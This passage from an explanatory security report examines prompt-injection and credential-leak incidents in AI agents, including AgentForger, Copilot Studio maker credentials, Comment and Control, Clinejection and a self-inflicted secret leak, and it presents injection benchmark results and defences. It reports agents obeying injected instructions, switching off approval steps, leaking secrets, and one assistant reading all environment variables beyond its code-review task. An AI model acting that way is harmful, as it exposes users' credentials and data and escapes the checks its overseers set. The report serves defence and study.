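2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook. By default, an agent has to ask before it sends mail or makes other changes, but the builder switched this to never asking.
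3. It published the agent and gave it a set of staggered hourly schedules, so that it ran every five minutes.
4. It started the agent in preview mode. Despite the name, a preview acts on the user's real accounts.

The attacker could then send the agent instructions by emailing the victim. On each run, the agent looked for new messages from the attacker, carried out the instructions in them through the connected services and emailed back the results. The victim didn't have to click anything else or keep ChatGPT open.

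In Zenity Labs' tests, the forged agent mapped the organisation's people, roles and current projects. It also found the terms of a planned acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned job cuts, and a file with every employee's pay. The researchers then had it send colleagues a Teams message under the victim's name with a link to a fake login page, and they tested a request to approve a $242,500 bank transfer.

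No connector token left OpenAI's systems, but The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the agent took a database username and password from Slack and emailed them to the attacker. The attacker could use those credentials without ChatGPT.

AgentForger combined a request-forgery flaw with an injected prompt, and this affects which defences could have stopped it. In ShadowLeak, the attacker's text arrived in an email, and a model might be trained to treat email content as untrusted. In AgentForger, the web page passed the attacker's text to the builder as if the user had typed it, so even a model that always prioritised the user's instructions over a stranger's might still have followed it. Such a model might also have followed the later emails, because the forged agent's standing instructions were to obey them.

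According to Zenity, a second cause was that the builder let the same prompt change the approval settings. An approval step offers little protection if a hijacked orchestrator can turn it off.

Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. The fix removed the part of the web address that carried the instruction, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), which made the attack public on July 23. This blocked the route Zenity had used, but it doesn't by itself prevent other text from reaching the builder and changing the approval settings.

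The attack worked only if the victim was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents, had connected at least one service, and clicked the link. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that anyone abused the flaw before OpenAI fixed it.

### Copilot Studio and the maker's credentials

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming. When the person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls its maker, adds a tool that requires a login, the tool can use either the maker's account or the account of whoever is talking to the agent. Microsoft (2026) warns that if the tool uses the maker's account, every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions.

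An insider can exploit an agent as a confused deputy. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of an agent that answers questions in Slack about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If the agent uses its maker's Jira account and the maker shares the agent with everyone in Slack, a contractor with access to only a few Slack channels can ask about tickets that Jira would not show them directly.

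Published accounts disagree about whether Copilot Studio uses the maker's credentials by default. BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged access, says Copilot Studio often selects the maker's credentials when someone sets up a tool. One of its researchers says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that they remain the default. Obsidian Security's *Maker Mode Security* (2026), from another vendor, makes the same claim. But Microsoft's documentation, in versions from January and May 2026, gives the end user's credentials as the default for connectors and flows (automated sequences of steps). It adds that makers who change this see a warning before they publish the agent.

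Microsoft's article on common misconfigurations says that tools use the end user's credentials by default, but also that the maker's credentials are "the default setting of certain tools", which it doesn't name. The default most likely varies by tool. A separate administrator setting may add to the confusion, because Microsoft describes both kinds of credential as enabled by default, which means only that makers may choose either one.

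Agents that start without a user require the maker's credentials, rather than just using them by default. An event trigger starts an agent when something happens, such as when a file arrives or a set time passes. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* states that a trigger can use only the maker's credentials, and that every action requiring a login must use them too if the agent is to run unattended.

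| Part of the agent | Whose credentials it uses |
|---|---|
| Connectors and flows | The user's by default, but the maker can substitute their own |
| Certain tools that Microsoft doesn't name | The maker's by default |
| Event triggers | Only the maker's |
| Logged-in actions of an unattended agent | Only the maker's |

This arrangement may change, because Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists triggers that run with the end user's credentials among Microsoft's planned features for 2026.

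Event triggers also expose the maker's access to outsiders. An agent that starts whenever an email arrives will read a stranger's text and act on it with the maker's rights. In a demonstration published by the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers emailed such an agent and got it to send them the names of its knowledge sources, the files it consults for answers. They then sent a second email to try to get the contents of one of those files, a list of customer accounts. They advise makers to specify which addresses can start an agent. This would block emails sent directly by strangers, but not necessarily a stranger's text forwarded by a trusted colleague.

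Microsoft treats the use of maker credentials as a matter of configuration and has responded with warnings and controls. One control lets administrators block maker credentials. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by the IT company Itelio, the block is off by default and was scheduled for general release on August 25, 2026. When an administrator turns it on, every tool in the environment immediately switches to the end user's credentials, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working. Companies that rely on unattended agents therefore have a reason to leave it off. Another notice on Itelio's site announced a feature that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe credentials, with a preview starting July 24.

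Microsoft lists maker credentials among ten misconfigurations that it observes "in the wild". The phrase means that Microsoft finds these settings in companies, so the list isn't evidence that attackers have exploited them.

### What the logs record

In all of these cases, the credentials were valid and the individual calls were ordinary, such as reading mail, searching files and sending messages. A service that logs these calls will normally record the account that the credential belongs to, but that account's owner may have had nothing to do with the instruction.

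| Case | Account the service sees | Who wrote the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent | The mailbox owner's | The sender of an email or the author of a shared file |
| AgentForger | The account of the employee who clicked | The sender of the link and the later emails |
| Copilot Studio agent shared with colleagues | The maker's | Whoever is using the agent |
| Copilot Studio agent started by incoming mail | The maker's | Possibly anyone who can email it |

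The log would accurately show that the victim's Teams account sent the link to the fake login page. It may also show that the request came through ChatGPT or Copilot Studio, but requests that employees make on purpose come through them too. A search for failed logins or unknown devices would probably find nothing, because the attacker never logs in.

Shared credentials make the record even less useful. If forty people use an agent that runs on one manager's account, the customer database may attribute all their searches to the manager. To find out who asked for a particular customer record, an investigator would have to match the database entry to the agent's conversation history by time. BeyondTrust's researcher says companies often haven't turned on auditing for the data their agents use, in which case there may be no entry to match.

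ShadowLeak left even less for the victim's company to find. The company's mail service might have a record of ChatGPT reading the inbox, but the employee had asked it to do that. OpenAI's servers sent the data to the attacker's, so the company's own network had no record of the transfer. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody used such attacks before the fixes.

To find out who wrote an instruction, investigators need a record of everything the model read before it made the call, including emails, web pages and stored memories. Without one, they may suspect the employee or assume that someone stole the employee's password. Changing the password would not erase a note in ChatGPT's memory or delete a forged agent.

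## How do the credentials themselves leak?

Credentials reach attackers in two broad ways. Some are in text the model reads, such as the database password that AgentForger's agent found in Slack, and the model can repeat them like any other text. Others stay outside that text, but the model can run a command that reads them or influence another program that holds them.

### From a pasted key to a stolen one

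Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide credential leakage into five stages in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI and use the paper to test the company's own credential vault, but the stages don't depend on that product.

Suppose an employee is fixing a script that issues refunds and pastes the company's payments key into the assistant's chat.

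1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters material that the orchestrator handles. Here it arrives in a chat message, but it could also be in a source file, a prompt template or the configuration of an MCP server.
2. Propagation: the systems around the model copy the secret. The message goes into the conversation history and perhaps a log. The model may write the key into the corrected script, and the memory system may store it.
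3. Trigger: something causes the orchestrator to disclose or misuse the secret. This can be an injected instruction, a malicious tool result or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. Execution: the key authorises an action, such as a refund to the wrong person. The possible damage depends on what the key permits.
5. Persistence: the key continues to work outside the orchestrator, the session and the company's own systems until it expires or someone revokes it.

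Months can pass between these stages. A key that someone pastes in March may still be in a log that an agent reads in September, and deleting the original message removes only one copy.

Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can eliminate introduction and propagation. If no reusable secret enters the model's context or the environment where its commands run, most of the copies are never made. This helps much less with execution, because an orchestrator that holds no secret can still be hijacked into an operation it is allowed to perform, as ShadowLeak showed.

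### Where a secret comes within the model's reach

The simplest way for credentials to leak is through the prompt. A user pastes a key into the chat, or a developer writes one into the system prompt or a tool's configuration. The model can then repeat the key in an answer or include it in a tool call. A system prompt instruction to keep the key secret is only more text, and Kenney and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the model to enforce such a rule.

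Developers store many keys in environment variables rather than in the prompt. The operating system gives these named values to a program when it starts, and any command the program launches normally receives a copy. If an orchestrator can run shell commands, as most coding agents can, one command may be enough to print the keys into the model's context.

Configuration files create a similar risk. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* covers a report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets. According to GitGuardian, the documentation for MCP servers often recommends putting credentials in configuration files, and this contributed to the exposure of more than 24,000 secrets. That is less than one in a thousand of the secrets GitGuardian found on GitHub in 2025, and secrets were leaking there long before MCP servers existed.

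Coding agents also write secrets into their own files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files in public GitHub repositories. The files contained 2,539 secrets, in about 2% of the repositories. These included the password for a production database and an administrator's key to a cloud account. Claude Code adds an ignore rule on the developer's own computer to keep the file out of published code, but the rule isn't saved with the project. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored the commit (the saved change) that altered the file.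 Anthropic told the researchers that it was looking into ways to prevent this.

Standard scanning tools missed many of the passwords. They look for the recognisable formats of API keys, and a password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word.

Logs keep requests, outputs and error messages so that people can investigate faults. An error message that repeats a failed request may also repeat the credential attached to that request. Anyone who can read the log can then read the credential, including an agent asked to investigate the fault.

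An orchestrator's memory can store a secret from one conversation and bring it back in another, where the model may be reading untrusted text. Apiiro found exposed secrets in published memory files and chat transcripts.

An attacker can also bypass the model and break into the place where a platform stores its users' secrets. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets belonging to applications on its platform and advised users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

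### Using a credential and stealing it

An attacker who steers an orchestrator can use its access only while it follows the attacker's instructions, but a copied bearer token can be used from any computer.

| | Use through the orchestrator | Theft of the credential |
|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | As long as the attacker can keep or repeat the hijack | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
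| Whether stopping the agent ends it | Usually | No |
| Where later actions appear | In the orchestrator's history, if it keeps one, and in the service's log | In the service's log only |
| Whether the agent's own rules apply | Yes, unless the attacker can change them | No |

The agent's safeguards include approval prompts, limits on which web addresses it may open, and the model's training to refuse suspicious requests. Radware had to rewrite its email many times before Deep Research complied, but a thief with a copied Gmail token could have used it without having to get past the model's refusals.

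A stolen token keeps its original scope and expiry time, so a thief can't send mail with a read-only token, and a short-lived token soon becomes useless. The thief's requests may also come from an unfamiliar computer or location, which could help defenders detect the theft.

### Comment and Control

In public code repositories, the same automated job can handle both outsiders' text and valuable secrets. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running such jobs, can start one whenever someone files an issue or opens a pull request. The jobs often need secrets, such as a key for an AI model or a token for publishing software, which GitHub supplies when the job starts. Several companies offer AI agents that run inside these jobs to review code or answer issues.

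In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack on three of these agents. Guan worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attacker writes an instruction on GitHub, and the agent reads it during its normal work, finds a secret in its own job and discloses it. The details below come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

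| Agent | Where the attacker's text was | What started the agent | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | The pull request | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one tool | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | The issue or comment | Added warnings to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | A person assigning the issue to Copilot | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

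The agents leaked the credentials through GitHub itself. The Claude agent reported a credential as if it were a security finding, or wrote it to the job's log. The Gemini agent posted its own API key as a comment on the issue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Guan got it to do this by adding a fake "trusted content" section, which the agent treated as authoritative.

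Copilot had more protection. In Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, GitHub had added three safeguards outside the model: environment variable filtering, secret scanning and a network firewall. Guan bypassed all three. A firewall's weakness here is that the agent needs access to GitHub to do its job, and the attacker can read what it posts there.

Not every repository with such an agent was exposed. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider opens a pull request from their own copy of the code. The pull-request version of the attack therefore depends on how the maintainers have set up the job. The default does not protect jobs that start from an issue.

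Guan told SecurityWeek that the fixes by Anthropic and Google did not solve the underlying problem. Google's agent had the same tools as before and more instructions to be careful. Anthropic had removed one tool instead of limiting the agent to the tools needed for a security review. Guan expected the attack on Claude to work again with different wording, but had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

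The Next Web reports that the vendors paid the researchers but issued no public advisories or CVEs. Many companies rely on CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, to find out which of their programs need updating. A team still running an old version of one of the agents would have had no standard warning.

Google published a later CVE, CVE-2026-12537, on June 24, 2026, but it describes a different flaw and so isn't the missing entry for Gemini. The official record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), concerns the same product running in the same kind of job. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attacker uses a malicious settings file to run code on the host machine before the product's protective sandbox starts. The attack doesn't require a model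 to obey an instruction. Version 0.39.1 fixed the flaw, and Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) credits the discovery of a command-injection flaw fixed in that version to Dan Lisichkin and Elad Meged, who were not part of Guan's group.

INCIBE lists a severity of 10.0, the maximum, under the newest scoring system and 7.8 under the previous one. Neither score measures the severity of Comment and Control.

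### Clinejection

The agents in Comment and Control disclosed secrets from their own jobs. Around the same time, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, found that an agent could also expose secrets from another job.

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a Claude-based agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing an issue. The job inserted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and allowed Claude to run shell commands, so a title could contain an instruction to download and run a stranger's program. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) reports noticing this flaw and testing it on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the program every time.

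The maintainers had taken some care with the job's permissions. Its GitHub token could read but not change the code, and could write to issues. The job's only other secret was a key for Anthropic's API. Willison (2026) explains in *6th March 2026* that the job had no access to the secrets for publishing new versions of Cline, which should have limited the damage from an injection.

Those publishing tokens belonged to a separate job that released a test version of Cline every night. But the two jobs shared a cache, a store of downloaded software components that saves time when building a program. On GitHub, a job can write to its repository's cache even if it doesn't need the cache. A program running in the issue-sorting job could crowd out the genuine components and replace them with altered ones. That night, the release job would load the altered components and run the attacker's code, which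 would have access to the publishing tokens.

GitHub had made this easier in November 2025, a month before Cline added the agent, when it began clearing old entries from an overfull cache immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could then replace the components within minutes, during a single run of the issue-sorting job.

The tokens for Cline's nightly releases could also publish its official releases, though they seemed less dangerous than the official release tokens. Two of the marketplaces where Cline distributes its editor extension, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to the publisher, and the same publisher released both versions. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package. But Cline used the same package for the nightly and official releases of its command-line program, so a token limited to that package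 could still publish both.

A list of the issue-sorting agent's permissions would not have included publishing software to Cline's users. The publishing tokens were never in the model's prompt or environment, so a rule against putting them there would not have helped. The five-stage chain begins with a secret reaching the agent's surroundings, but here the agent could alter what a more privileged job would run.

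### The token that stayed active

Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately on January 1, 2026, and tried again by email and direct message over the next five weeks. The only response was an apparently automated message with a ticket number. Khan published the details on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, someone anonymously emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan passed the information on. Cline replied on February 11 that it had replaced every publishing credential and that the old ones no longer worked.

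Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, that the team had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed one did not appear there.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The agent that had given access to the tokens had been removed eight days earlier. That prevented further theft by the same route, but the token already taken still worked.

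The release contained one change, a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The editor extensions, which Cline said had reached 5 million installs, were not affected, because the team had replaced the extensions' tokens correctly.

grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives a figure close to what the program's usual download rate would suggest. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces an estimate from the security company Socket of around 90,000 downloads a week, which is about 4,300 in eight hours. Some of those downloads would come from automated builds, so the number of developers affected was probably lower.

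The consequences were mild only because of what the publisher chose to add. With the same token, the publisher could have released a program that stole passwords from every computer that installed it. Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, notes that the long-lived token let the publisher bypass the process that Cline's maintainers had set up for trusted releases. The release still appeared in npm's public records.

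Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and publishes with short-lived credentials issued to a specific build job. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works instead of relying on a management page.

### How did the publisher get the token?

Nobody has established how the person who published the release obtained the token, but many reports treat the answer as known. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for instance, states that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" that Khan had disclosed. Rizwan explains how the flaw could have exposed the token and says that a third party used it, but doesn't say how that party got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that the exact method "has not been publicly confirmed".

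Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly release job failed several times in an unusual way that matches a tool Khan had written to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, is much more certain. Bargury used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from January 28, whose title contained an injected instruction very similar to Khan's. Khan's test repository had been public, so a stranger could have copied the idea before Khan published it. Bargury claims with high confidence that the account behind the issue stole the credentials and later published the release.

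The archive is good evidence that someone tried the attack on Cline's real repository, and the failed nightly jobs a few days later fit that explanation. But the account's owner had deleted the program that the issue told Claude to run, and Bargury could not recover it. Bargury's evidence also doesn't directly connect the account to the person who used the token three weeks later. Prompt injection is the most likely way in, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

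Published timelines also disagree about when Cline found its mistake. grith says the team noticed the wrong deletion on February 11 and replaced the credentials again. In messages that Khan reproduces, Cline claimed on February 11 that the replacement was complete and corrected itself only after the unauthorized release. Khan's version fits the events better, since a token revoked on February 11 could not have been used to publish anything on February 17.

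### A leak with no attacker

An orchestrator can expose a secret without reading any malicious text. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a case from NordLayer, a network security company. When an AI coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, it read all the environment variables on the computer, which exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the exposed secrets included production passwords and tokens for human-resources systems.

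This account comes from a vendor whose products address the problem it describes. The "confession" in the headline is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible description of its own actions whether or not it is accurate. A record of the commands it ran would be better. Still, the behaviour is believable, because programmers often print every variable to find a missing setting, and a model trained on their work may well do the same.

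A warning in one session has no effect on the next unless the orchestrator stores it and supplies it again, which also explains the repetition.

In Kenney and colleagues' terms, the trigger was an ordinary model error. A filter scanning incoming text for injected instructions would have found none, and a model that resisted every injection could still have run the same command. The secrets were exposed because the assistant could read them, even though it did not need them for a code review.

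## Can training and filtering prevent the hijack?

Most of the attacks described so far began with a model following a stranger's text, so the most direct remedy would be a model that never follows such text. The best models of 2026 refuse nearly all injected instructions in tests, but they still follow a few, and an attacker can try many times.

### Training, marking and screening

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The system prompt then outranks the user's request, and both should outrank an instruction in an email. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the training was meant to increase the model's resistance to malicious instructions without making it worse at legitimate tasks.

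The program that assembles the prompt can also mark untrusted text, for instance by putting a fetched web page between tags. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a marking technique called spotlighting. The marks help only if the model has learned to treat marked text as untrusted.

Classifiers add a check outside the main model. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect each tool result for anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Some of its products add a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

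In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that all these methods are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

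### How often do injections still succeed?

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, with goals such as stealing data or moving money. The benchmark consists of 1,130 of their attacks that tended to work on more than one model. For Astra, Gray Swan used a set of 1,810.

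| Model | 1,130 attacks, 1 attempt | 1,130 attacks, 15 attempts | 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |

The figures for Opus 5 and Astra aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, and Astra had its safeguards switched on while Opus 5 ran without extra ones. Both sets consist of attacks that people wrote before these two models came out, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve by working on either model directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks adapted to a prompt injection defence can bypass it.

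Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. In a test on coding tasks, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but Shade broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. With the probes on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded and Shade broke four scenarios. Without probes, 7.03% of attempts had succeeded against the previous model, Opus 4.8. Even this test probably overstates Opus 5's resistance somewhat, because Shade had practised on older models.

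Attack success rates also depend heavily on what the orchestrator is doing. VentureBeat compares two February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

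Five months later, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

OpenAI's internal tests also show rapid progress. Astra failed to resist 0.21% of indirect injections, down from 3.77% for its predecessor. But OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and these tests, so Astra had practised against a similar attacker. The 8.5% in Gray Swan's test, which allows 15 attempts, is a useful outside check.

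### Cheaper models

Companies often run high-volume work, such as sorting incoming mail, on cheaper models than the ones at the top of these tables. Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models on injections that present an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the action at an average rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

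These are rates of attempts in a sandbox, a closed test environment where the calls could do no harm, not rates of real breaches. They come from one author's benchmark, and there is no paired confidence interval for the two averages, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both groups also included models with unusually high rates.

Other tests don't consistently show that cheaper or less capable models are easier to hijack. In Anthropic's comparison, 43.9% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded within 15 attempts, more than twice the rate for Sol, its more capable relative. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Luna did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, failing 2.94% of the time compared with Sol's 3.77%. A company therefore can't safely infer a model's resistance to hijacking from its price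 or from a single benchmark.

### Small rates and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail. With 1,000 attempts and a 0.1% success rate per attempt, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.5% success rate, the chance is about 99%.

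Independence means that the result of one attempt reveals nothing about the next. Several published tests give both a rate per attempt and a rate after many attempts, which allows a rough check of this assumption.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
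| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, coding with probes | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, probably because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every assistant obeys one injection in a thousand, or that one assistant in a thousand always obeys and the rest never do. In the second case, sending a thousand emails to a typical assistant would achieve nothing.

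The assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour, as it did with ShadowLeak, where each refusal helped Radware's researchers improve the next email. An attacker who finds a reliable wording can send it to many companies that use the same model. The formula gives the chance of at least one success but does not estimate how many victims a success would bring.

### Are criminals using prompt injection?

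The number of attempts depends on whether criminals bother to make them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, many of which Google says came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, the real injections included pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, instructions telling AI agents to stay away, and some malicious attacks.

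A small number tried to make an AI system send out data. But Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's researchers, who did not see many of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025 and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. The search covered public web pages, excluding social media, so it can't show what arrives in private mailboxes.

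Other security companies have found attacks aimed at money and credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten injections that Forcepoint discovered, including some meant to commit financial fraud, delete data or steal API keys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers Zscaler's July report of websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

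Criminals have also started selling the tools to one another. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July, describes advertisements on criminal forums for programs that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools were still experimental, and one sample PDF had its instruction in a part of the file that an AI agent might not process. Proofpoint suggests that most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

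In October, Barracuda described a phishing email with a malicious attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might still present it as urgent in its summary. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

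Forever Security found a more direct attack on a customer's computer, where a planted file contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install malicious software. The company's product blocked the attack. In the company's own tests, Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, 2026). When the researchers tested Claude Code with a different file they had written, it gave up the user's login token about half the time.

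These rates are far higher than those in the system cards. The kind of file involved probably explains part of the difference. Coding agents are supposed to follow the instruction files in a project folder, much as they follow installed skills, so training a model to distrust web pages and emails may not help. Forever Security also sells protection against such attacks, and its tests are not a random sample of what agents encounter.

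Confirmed victims remain rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number at a handful in May, though it could be higher because ordinary logs rarely reveal such attacks. The evidence shows that criminals are experimenting with prompt injection and have begun to sell it, but not that they are using it widely with success.

### Lowering the rate and limiting the damage

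The NCSC believes prompt injection may never be fully removed the way parameterised queries removed the equivalent flaw in databases. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A company should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and judge the possible impact as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. The NCSC recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, including designs that limit what the model may do after reading a stranger's text. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be unsuitable.

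Developers don't claim to have eliminated the problem either. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

They argue that lower rates still matter a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success. By that measure, Gray Swan's attacks would need about 32 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 500 against Opus 5. Anthropic adds that its tests deliberately favor attackers, who in practice don't know the details of the target system and risk detection with each attempt. The NCSC article advises companies to monitor failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker still refining an attack.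 But if attackers rehearse on their own accounts, the victim will have few failures to notice.

The two positions concern different parts of the same calculation. If an assistant reads *N* hostile messages in a year, a share *p* of them hijack it, and each hijack does average damage *D*, then

expected loss = *N* × *p* × *D*.

Training and filtering reduce *p*, and a smaller access set reduces *D*. Suppose the refund assistant reads 1,000 hostile messages a year and obeys 0.1% of them, or one. If its payments key can issue a $50,000 refund and the attacker gets one refund per hijack, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. A model with a tenth of the hijack rate would reduce this to $5,000. Keeping the original model but limiting each refund to $90 would reduce it to $90.

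A limit that the payment service enforces also holds against untested attacks, whereas a measured hijack rate *p* covers only the attacks in the test. But any limit has to leave the assistant the access its job requires. A hijacked assistant can misuse that access, so a lower hijack rate is still valuable.

The terms also affect one another. An attacker will spend more time on an assistant that can move $50,000 than on one that can only summarise web pages. A Forcepoint researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine calls the latter "low-risk". If a company responds to a safer model by connecting it to payroll and removing approval steps, the damage from each hijack can grow faster than the rate of hijacks falls. If there were a tenth as many hijacks but each did twenty times the damage, the company's expected loss would double.

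## How can credentials be kept from being stolen or reused?

Even if some injections will always succeed, a company can keep a hijacked assistant from giving away keys by storing them in a credential broker, a trusted program that holds the keys so that the model never sees them. Services can also issue tokens that work for only one program or for only a few minutes, which makes a stolen copy of little use. These measures protect against theft, but they do much less to stop an attacker from using the assistant's access through the assistant itself.

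### How a credential broker works

In the refund example, the assistant needs the company's payments key. With a broker, the refund takes five steps:

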